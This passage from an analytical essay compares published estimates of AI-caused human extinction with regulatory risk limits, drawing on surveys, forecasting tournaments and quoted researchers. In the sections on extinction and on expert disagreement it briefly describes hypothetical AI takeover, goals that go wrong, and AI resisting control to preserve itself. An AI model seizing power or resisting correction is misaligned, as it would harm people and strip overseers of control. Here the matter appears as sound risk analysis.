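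10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹²

Only if every later step were certain would the target permit a one-in-a-million risk of extinction.

This is the only one of the three cases in which a numerical target affected the work. Engineers on the joint American and European mission designed the return capsule to meet the target, and made it strong enough to land without a parachute so that a parachute failure could not break it open. But Congress declined to fund the existing American programme in January 2026, before officials had to decide whether a finished capsule was safe enough to bring Martian rock to Earth.

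Their calculation would have depended on engineers having thought of every way the capsule could fail. In 2004 NASA's *Genesis* capsule, which carried harmless particles from the solar wind, crashed in the Utah desert and broke open. Its parachutes did not deploy because engineers had designed the capsule with the sensors that trigger them upside down.

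## Published estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction

Every published probability that AI will kill everyone is somebody's judgement. Physicists used the Moon's long survival to put an upper bound on one danger from colliders, but no comparable evidence exists for AI. The figures range from below 0.01% to above 95%. People in the field call such a figure "p(doom)", the probability of doom, but they also use the term for disasters that most people would survive.

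### The survey of AI researchers

The most widely quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Of the 2,778 researchers who took part, 1,321 estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because some respondents gave very high estimates. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

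AI Impacts randomly gave other respondents different versions of the question. One covered only cases where humans fail to control advanced AI, and another set a deadline of 100 years. In a separate question, almost everyone also estimated the chance that the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The median answer to that last question was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though researchers' median estimate of when such machines would arrive moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

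### Forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, usually months or a few years ahead. Unlike AI Impacts, the institute asked about extinction alone. Grace and colleagues report that the superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, at 0.10 to 0.75% for the superforecasters and 0.49 to 10% for the AI experts.

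*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus estimated on average a 5% chance that humanity goes extinct or nearly so by 2100. AI accounts for about 3 percentage points of this.

| Source | Date | Respondents | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, general question | 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% |
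| Grace and colleagues, loss of control | 2023 | 661 AI researchers | The same, caused by inability to control AI | None | 10% | – |
| Grace and colleagues, 100 years | 2023 | 655 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Grace and colleagues, long-run effects | 2023 | 2,704 AI researchers | "Extremely bad", such as extinction | None | 5% | 9% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | 88 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% | – |
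| Tournament, AI experts | 2022 | Some of 59 subject experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% | – |
| Tournament, specialists in existential risk | 2022 | 15 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 4.75% | – |
| Metaculus | March 2026 | Website users | Extinction or near-extinction, AI's share | 2100 | – | About 3% |

The 14.4% comes from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which calls it an extinction risk although the question also covered disempowerment.

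Forecasting sites normally reward accuracy, but they can't reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction. Growiec and Prettner quote a warning that Metaculus users can safely predict survival, because nobody will care about points if everyone is dead. Forecasters have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Kestin and Soares (2026) point out in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that AI systems became capable of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than Metaculus users predicted in 2021. Someone who expects powerful AI too late will tend to underestimate the risk it poses before 2100, although that error alone doesn't show what the right estimate is.

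### What individuals have said

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. He was supporting a colleague who had resigned in protest, and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports both statements.

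Others have given higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. It also cites a news report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Yann LeCun is at the other extreme. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks. Growiec and Prettner list his figure as below 0.01%, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a 2023 post by LeCun for a figure of below 1%. These upper bounds differ by a factor of 100, which would matter a great deal in a comparison with regulatory limits.

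The next table gives the outcome each person had in mind, as far as the sources record it. Several quotations come from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which promotes a book warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

| Person | Date | Figure | Outcome | Deadline or condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within a decade | Axios |
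| Geoffrey Hinton | Reported 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction | None given | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2024 | "More than 50 percent" | The "existential threat" | None given | If Anyone Builds It |
| Victoria Krakovna | 2023 | "Like 20 percent or something" | Krakovna's own death from AI | Before 2100 | If Anyone Builds It |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Within 10 years of building powerful AI | If Anyone Builds It |
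| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 46% | Humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" | Within 10 years of building powerful AI | If Anyone Builds It |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | About 10% | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | Within a century | Growiec and Prettner |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | Axios |
| Yann LeCun | Undated | Below 0.01% | "Doom" | None given | Growiec and Prettner |

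Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, appears twice, with figures that are far apart. Lists of p(doom) estimates usually give one number per person, so they would omit one of his. They can also make old remarks look current. Growiec and Prettner give 5 to 50% as the view of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. That range matches a 2011 interview in which Legg said, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this."

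### Extinction and other catastrophes

Christiano's two estimates differ because they cover different outcomes. He gives a 46% chance that humanity ruins its future and a 20% chance that most humans die, which implies at least a 26% chance of a ruined future in which most people do not die. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives only the 46% figure, in a list that follows a sentence about extinction, although it notes that the definition of doom varies.

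Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. He earlier gave a 10 to 25% chance that something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Neither of these much-quoted figures is a probability of extinction, since both phrases could include extinction but also a war or a dictatorship that leaves most people alive.

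Ord, a philosopher, estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction and also a future in which people survive but can never recover. Growiec and Prettner describe Ord's figure as a probability of extinction, which is too narrow.

A takeover by AI is different again, because it describes who is in control, not how many people die. AI might seize power and kill everyone, or keep people alive without letting them make important decisions. Growiec and Prettner also allow for a takeover that benefits people because the AI's goals suit them. Christiano, whom OpenAI appointed to its board in September 2026, wrote that month that if people permanently lose control of superintelligence, "most people could die". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing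 a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano gives no probability of extinction in either remark.

### How moderate disagreements become large ones

Most individuals do not explain how they reached their number. One way to see what might lie behind it is to break the disaster into steps. Growiec and Prettner use four probabilities:

- p₁: AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people arrives by a given date.
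- p₂: if it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions.
- p₃: if it takes over, its goals conflict with human wellbeing from the start.
- p₄: if its goals are good at first, they later go wrong and nobody can correct them.

Doom, which here includes permanent disempowerment, can come from bad goals at the start or from goals that go bad later:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

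Someone who considers each step as likely as not gets:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 19%

Someone who puts the first probability at 0.2 and the others at 0.1 gets:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.38%

Growiec and Prettner chose the inputs for the second result so that it would equal the superforecasters' median. They know of no study that has asked experts for these four probabilities. But the example shows that two people whose estimates differ by at most a factor of five at each step can reach final probabilities about fifty times apart.

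A single number also doesn't show what a person expects governments and companies to do. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to p(doom) partly for this reason. One person may give a high figure because they think disaster is impossible to prevent, and another because they think people could prevent it but won't. Williams's 70% assumes that nobody slows AI down, so it can't be compared directly with Hubinger's figure, which has no such condition.

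### How wording changes the answer

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the probability of that outcome from losing control cannot be higher than its probability from AI in general. Yet the researchers who answered the question about losing control gave a median of 10%, twice the median for the general question. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the most likely explanation is that mentioning a specific cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

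The format of the answer may affect estimates far more. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods describes an experiment in which the organisers of the 2022 tournament showed one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those given in reply to an ordinary question. If the effect were equally large among AI researchers, their median estimate would fall from 5% to roughly 1 in 20 million, which is below the best-known regulatory limit.

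AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that this would happen. A researcher who believes in a one-in-a-million risk but feels obliged to enter a whole percentage would presumably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave much higher answers, such as 50%, and it is hard to believe they meant a tiny risk. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and so have had more time to notice such a mistake, give similar or slightly higher numbers. As far as AI Impacts knows, nobody has repeated the experiment.

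These arguments make it unlikely that 5% is a clumsy way of writing one in a million, but they don't show that 5% is accurate. AI Impacts calls the forecasts rough estimates and says that experts' predictions are often inconsistent.

### Who answers

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15% replied. If researchers who worry about AI were more likely to reply, the median estimate would be too high. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported links between the survey and effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

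The organisers tried to prevent this kind of bias. Their invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and they paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5%. This is the best evidence against such bias, because these respondents are unlikely to have joined out of concern about extinction.

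In March 2026, Kestin and Soares asked the audience at a public talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* almost the same question. Among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the talk, the median answer beforehand was in the 40 to 60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, but the question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had progressed rapidly in the more than two years since the researchers were surveyed.

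### Why experts disagree

Field surveyed 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers to try to find out why AI experts disagree so much about the chance of extinction. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and said how well they knew certain technical ideas. Field did not collect their estimates of the probability of extinction.

Their answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that may resist control and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

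The more people knew about AI safety research, the less they tended to hold the tool view. One idea in the survey was scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew this idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Only 21% of the whole sample knew much about instrumental convergence, the argument that AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources.

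Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments, as opposed to rejecting them. The data allow other explanations. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and the safety researchers, about a tenth of the sample, were both unusually worried and unusually well read. The link is also fairly weak. Knowledge of instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief:

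(−0.23)² ≈ 0.05

Field also gave each participant one of four short texts to read, including a control article that did not mention extinction, but opinions barely changed. The Harvard talk had more effect on newcomers. Of 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The main speaker, Soares, co-wrote the book and argued its case, so the result shows that an hour of persuasion can change newcomers' estimates, but not that those estimates became more accurate.

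### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Kauk still used the 2023 answers as the benchmark in November 2026. Those answers predate most of the progress that prompted the warnings of September 2026, so they are a poor guide to what AI researchers believe now.

More recent surveys have mostly covered topics other than the chance of extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of respondents to an AI Impacts question about the pace of progress said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. Opinion may have shifted, but the two questions differed.

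A team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the answers as evidence against the idea that researchers are preoccupied with extinction. The finding is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 1 in 20 and still worry more about harms that seem nearly certain. In the 2023 survey, 86% of researchers called the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern.

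Kauk also put the 2023 question to 241 AI language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement adds little evidence about the risk because the models learned from human writing that includes published estimates, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

### Which figures give a person's chance of being killed

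Regulatory limits on individual risk usually concern death or a potentially fatal disease. Only one person in the table, Google DeepMind researcher Krakovna, answered the equivalent question about AI, and gave the 20% estimate "off the top of my head".

Hubinger's figure is close to the chance that a person alive today will die in an AI-caused extinction, because most people would otherwise survive the next ten years. A person's total risk of being killed by AI would be somewhat higher, because AI could also kill many people without killing everyone.

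The tournament and Metaculus figures apply in full only to people who would otherwise live until 2100. The Metaculus figure also includes disasters that leave a few survivors.

Christiano's 20% gives a minimum. If there is a 20% chance that more than half of humanity dies, an average person's chance of dying is more than 10%:

0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10

This estimate applies only if people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and it covers deaths from any cause in the following ten years.

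The survey's 5% is harder to convert into a risk of death. A researcher who gave that answer to the general question thinks the chance of extinction is at most 5%, and possibly much less, because the 5% includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered. AI Impacts says some respondents mentioned such outcomes in their comments. The general question also has no deadline, so part of the 5% may concern people not yet born. Amodei's 25% cannot be converted into a risk of death because "really, really badly" does not specify how many people would die.

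## The comparison worked out, and whether the numbers can be compared

Comparing an AI estimate with a regulatory limit takes one division, provided that both cover the same length of time. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI kills a particular person during their lifetime:

0.05 ÷ 10⁻⁶ = 50,000 times the American de minimis level for carcinogens

0.05 ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 500 times the EPA's presumed upper limit

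0.05 ÷ 10⁻³ = 50 times OSHA's benchmark

All three American figures cover a lifetime or a working life, while Britain's upper limit for the public is annual. Over 70 years, that limit adds up to a risk of death of about 7 in 1,000, and a 5% probability of extinction is only about seven times that.

The British limit for workers comes closer still. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the risk over a 45-year career is:

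1 − 0.999⁴⁵ ≈ 4.4%

A 5% lifetime risk is only slightly above the maximum Britain would normally permit for a worker, although hardly any British job is that dangerous.

| Estimate | Probability | ÷ 10⁻⁶ (American de minimis level) | ÷ 10⁻⁴ (EPA's upper limit) | ÷ 10⁻³ (OSHA's benchmark) | ÷ 7 × 10⁻³ (British public upper limit over 70 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna, own death before 2100 | 20% | 200,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 29 |
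| Hubinger, within a decade | Over 10% | Over 100,000 | Over 1,000 | Over 100 | Over 14 |
| Survey of AI researchers, median | 5% | 50,000 | 500 | 50 | 7 |
| Tournament, AI experts | 3% | 30,000 | 300 | 30 | 4 |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 0.38% | 3,800 | 38 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| LeCun, lower of two reported figures | Below 0.01% | Below 100 | Below 1 | Below 0.1 | Below 0.02 |

A ratio below 1 means the estimated risk is within the limit. The table treats every estimate as one person's lifetime risk of death, which only loosely fits the survey's 5%.

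Most of these figures leave out deaths in disasters short of extinction. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with its organisers, reports that it also asked for the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. By 2100, the superforecasters' median was 2.13% and the AI experts' was 12%. If each catastrophe short of extinction killed only one person in ten, an average person's risk according to the superforecasters would be:

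0.38% + 0.1 × (2.13% − 0.38%) ≈ 0.56%

The same sum for the AI experts gives 3.9%. Counting smaller catastrophes therefore raises the ratios by almost half for the superforecasters and by 30% for the experts.

### The risk in a single year

For limits that apply to each year, the deadline matters as much as the probability. If Hubinger's 10% falls evenly over ten years, the annual risk is:

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%

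A 1% annual risk of death is roughly 100 times the British upper limit for the public, ten times the limit for workers and 20,000 times the American goal for prompt death from a reactor accident. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cites Williams's conditional estimate of 70% within three years, which comes to 33% a year.

The superforecasters' estimate gives a very different result. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, it is:

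0.0038 ÷ 78 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year

This is about 50 times the British de minimis level but half the upper limit. It would put AI in the tolerable band, where risks must be reduced to a level as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

The forecasters did not expect the risk to be spread evenly over time, however. Hadshar also gives their estimates for 2030 and 2050. Subtracting each estimate from the next shows how much risk they saw in each period, though only approximately, because the middle forecaster may be a different person for each date.

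| Period | Superforecasters, risk per year | AI experts, risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2030 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2031–2050 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2051–2100 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

In 2022 the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million. Divided over eight years, this is below even the British de minimis level. The AI experts' figures exceed the British upper limit for the public from 2031 onwards, but never the limit for workers.

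The danger may be concentrated in far fewer years than these periods suggest, for example those just after AI overtakes people at most work. If the superforecasters' whole 0.38% fell within five years, the risk during that time would be:

0.0038 ÷ 5 = 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ a year

This is more than seven times the British upper limit for the public. Any period shorter than 38 years would put the annual risk above that limit.

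After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence, AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, although the new question covered extinction from any cause, not just AI. If such AI arrived in 2070 and the entire 1% risk were spread over the following 30 years, the annual risk would be about three times the British upper limit.

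Nobody can say with confidence which years those would be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers' median dates differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about automating labour or about machines that can do most human jobs. A lifetime limit avoids this problem because it limits the total risk, however that risk is spread over the years.

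### What a sceptic would have to believe

Someone who thinks the 5% estimate is almost certainly nonsense may still face a risk above some limits. Suppose that this sceptic gives a 1% chance that the estimate is right and a 99% chance that the true risk is zero:

0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0 = 5 × 10⁻⁴

The result is 500 times the American de minimis level of one in a million and five times the EPA's upper limit, but half of OSHA's benchmark and about a fourteenth of the British public limit over 70 years. To get below the de minimis level, the sceptic would have to give the 5% estimate less than a 1-in-50,000 chance of being right. That chance would have to be less than 1 in 500 to get below the EPA's upper limit, 1 in 50 for OSHA's benchmark, and about 1 in 7 for the British limit.

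In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates objects to averages of this kind. The paper's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%. But Bates argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, because a few very high possibilities can dominate the average even if the risk is probably much lower.

That is a good reason to report the whole range, but the average is still the right figure for one person's chance of dying. If one of a hundred unlabelled bottles holds a poison that kills 5% of the people who drink it, the typical bottle is harmless, but someone who drinks from a random bottle has a 5-in-10,000 chance of dying.

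A more serious problem is that this method can make almost any alarming claim look important. If somebody predicts an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, a listener who gives the prediction a 1-in-800,000 chance of being right should already put the chance of a landing at one in a million. Few people can be so sure that a disputed claim is false, so a one-in-a-million limit is a poor test for such claims. The higher limits are more useful, but then it matters whether the 5% estimate deserves even 1% credence.

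### Frequencies and degrees of belief

The alien example comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk. Their essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, points to a real difference between regulatory limits and AI estimates. According to Adler, agencies' numerical limits on individual risk use frequencies, such as the share of exposures that cause cancer. The AI estimates are degrees of belief, which measure how strongly somebody expects an event.

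Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there is no set of similar cases for extinction by AI. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, argues that the same problem applies to deaths AI has already caused, because there are too few to show a trend and they involve today's systems, not the future ones people fear.

A reliable theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would throw up enough dust to destroy agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop, and they say that without past cases or a theory, forecasters can only guess.

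Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record gives little reason to trust someone's estimates of rare dangers, because ordinary scoring barely penalises people who exaggerate them. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an answer below 1%. It would take about 100 million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that this forecaster is worse under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. This matters here because regulatory limits depend on the difference between 1% and one in a million.

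Those huge numbers depend on mixing a few rare events with many ordinary ones. A test that used only rare events would be much quicker. If somebody gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent one-in-a-million events, probably none would happen, and the chance of that would be only about 5% if the 1% were right:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

But success in such a test would not show that a forecaster understands AI. The existing evidence is inconclusive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, which gives no reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion.

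Regulatory figures also depend on judgement, though less than estimates of AI risk do. In the example of the hundred animals without a tumour, the choice between two models of cancer changed the permitted dose about fortyfold. Adler says that leading American agencies have generally resisted giving each model a probability and averaging the results, so the official figure depends on which model they choose. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%.

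### Looking for similar cases

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tries to supply the missing comparisons. One set of cases is species that died out after a more intelligent one appeared, such as the large animals that vanished soon after humans arrived. The weighted average for this set is 6.7%. Another is earlier inventions that people thought might be extremely dangerous. None of them caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff uses a statistical rule that in effect starts with half an extinction and half a survival already on record. After *n* harmless inventions, the estimated risk from the next one is:

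0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1)

With ten earlier inventions this gives 4.5%, and with 80 it gives 0.6%. The answer depends on how many inventions one decides to count.

Across all the comparisons, Freitas-Groff gets starting estimates of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070, and describes the work as rough. The work counters the claim that no comparison is possible, but the range is too wide to settle on a number. Even the lowest estimate is 100 times one in a million, though it only equals the EPA's upper limit and, spread over 50 years, is only twice the British de minimis level.

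### Acting without a reliable number

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson argues that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for too much certainty. He points out that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle would rule out a large share of existing law.

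Tokson recommends maximin, a rule for choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule, if regulation reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, a government need not wait to regulate until it can measure the costs and benefits.

This is a good argument against doing nothing, but it does not justify the comparison with regulatory limits, because maximin does not depend on a probability of 5% or any other precise figure. Without some way to exclude far-fetched dangers, maximin would also require governments to prepare for aliens. And it supports restricting AI only if the restrictions do not risk a catastrophe of their own, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe they do. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their essay at AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of that if the risks are so uncertain.

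Tokson also defends the estimates. Like Growiec and Prettner, he breaks the disaster into steps, and he argues that AI's progress so far and the extinction of other species provide evidence about those steps. He overstates the support for a high figure when he says a majority of AI experts put the risk at 10% or more. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 41.2% and 51.4% of the surveyed researchers gave an answer above 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

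Others see a more modest role for such numbers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that subjective probabilities could help express uncertainty where experts disagree. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) also defends their use in policy. Hickman discloses that she works for the forecasting site Metaculus.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes replacing the single probability with two numbers. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might guess that the chance of rolling a star is 1 in 3. But the evidence guarantees only a 1-in-6 chance, which Lohn calls Belief, and allows a chance as high as 4 in 6, which Lohn calls Plausibility. The two numbers differ because you don't know what is on the other three sides.

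Lohn shows that two experts can both estimate 25% while holding very different views. One may have strong evidence both for and against disaster, with Belief and Plausibility both at 25%. The other may know almost nothing, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. Compared with a risk of one in a million, the second expert's Belief is 1,000 times as high, and the Plausibility is nearly a million times as high.

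Whether a regulator should use Belief or Plausibility depends on who has the burden of proof. After the Benzene decision, OSHA had to show that a risk was significant before it could act, which is closer to a test of Belief. The second expert's Belief would only just reach OSHA's benchmark of 1 in 1,000. A rule that requires a company to prove its product safe is closer to a test of Plausibility, and AI would fail that test by a huge margin under the same expert's view.

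None of this supplies a correct figure to replace 5%. Using the superforecasters' median instead would make every ratio 13 times smaller, and using Freitas-Groff's lowest figure would make every ratio 500 times smaller. The researchers' median would have to be 50,000 times too high for the true probability to be one in a million. The experiment with answer formats shows that an error of that size is possible, though AI Impacts gave good reasons to doubt that it explains the researchers' answers.

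### Cautious limits and central guesses

Regulators usually compare their limits with deliberately high estimates of risk, as the EPA and the FDA do for carcinogens. For food additives that do not cause cancer, the FDA typically takes the largest dose that did no visible harm to animals and divides it by 100, according to Adler. By contrast, the AI figures in the table are mostly medians, so half of the respondents gave higher estimates.

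Treating AI the same way would widen the gap. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts answered 12% or more, which is four times their median. A quarter of the superforecasters answered 1% or more, which is 2.6 times theirs. The nuclear safety goals are an exception, because the NRC compares them with average estimates.

On the other hand, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the AI medians are already too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to study it or become forecasters. One common scoring rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to give a higher estimate.

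The tournament provides some weak evidence on this point. For questions about distant dates, it rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. The top 20% of superforecasters at this task gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, which is about a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters but still 880 times one in a million. The top 20% of AI experts gave 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all experts, but that group had only five people. Hadshar cautions that nobody has shown that people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate about the distant future.

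### One factory and a whole technology

Most of the limits apply to a single source of risk, whereas the AI estimates cover every company and every system. The EPA assesses individual factories, the FDA assesses one drug at a time, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the British nuclear limits per plant per year.

If ten companies contributed equally to a 5% risk, each would account for about 0.5%. That is 5,000 times one in a million and 50 times the EPA's upper limit, but slightly below the British limit for the public over 70 years. It would take 50,000 companies contributing equally to bring each one's share down to one in a million.

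Dividing the risk in this way makes sense only if different sources endanger different people. A factory mainly affects its neighbours, most of whom do not live beside ten other factories. Every AI company that could cause human extinction endangers the same eight billion people, so each person bears the total risk from all of them. Aviation regulators set one limit for all the possible failures on an aircraft and divided it among them. The same approach to AI would divide both the limit and the risk among the companies, so the ratio of risk to limit would not change.

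Comparing AI with other whole technologies also narrows the gap in some cases. The motoring risk that the FDA cited in 1977 came to about 1 in 57 over 70 years. A 5% risk is about three times that, and 0.38% is about a fifth of it. HSE's figure for electricity is far lower, adding up to about 7 in 100,000 over 70 years, and 5% is roughly 700 times that. But these are risks people live with, not limits set by a regulator, and motorists have some control over how much they drive.

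### The world without AI

An incremental risk is the difference between two futures, and the estimates for AI describe only one of them. AI might prevent a nuclear war or an engineered plague that would otherwise have killed everyone. Growiec and Prettner report that Metaculus users attribute about 3 of their 5 percentage points of extinction risk to AI. If AI removed all the other dangers, its net effect would be an increase of only 1 point:

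3 − 2 = 1 percentage point

This would cut the ratio to a third. For the superforecasters the effect could be larger. Their median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was 1%, which leaves 0.62% for causes other than AI. An AI that removed all of that risk would lower the total, even after adding its own 0.38%. But their separate estimates for nuclear war, disease and natural disasters add up to only 0.09%, so AI would still add at least 0.29% on those figures. Both calculations assume, very generously, that AI prevents every other cause of extinction, and they leave out its other benefits.

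The risk a company adds also depends on what would happen without its AI. The company may add a large risk if the alternative is no advanced AI at all, but almost none if its competitors would build much the same thing. Suppose the risk is 5% with ten companies and 4.8% without one of them. That company's incremental risk is 0.2%, which is still 2,000 times one in a million. If each of the ten companies accepted responsibility only for its own 0.2%, the increments would add up to 2%, and no company would be responsible for the remaining 3%.

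The argument fails if regulators instead measure the chance that a company's own AI kills someone, whatever would have happened otherwise.

A reader commenting at AI as Normal Technology also noted that for asteroids, one can estimate the risk if nobody tries to deflect them and then see how much an attempt would help. AI has no clear equivalent, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. Two people who both estimate a 5% chance of extinction may therefore be assuming very different amounts of safety work.

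A sceptic can combine several of these objections by starting from the superforecasters' 0.38%, subtracting 0.09% for other dangers that AI might remove, and dividing the rest among ten companies. The result is 0.029% per company, which is less than a third of OSHA's benchmark but still about three times the EPA's upper limit and 290 times one in a million.

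## Proposals to set a numerical limit for AI

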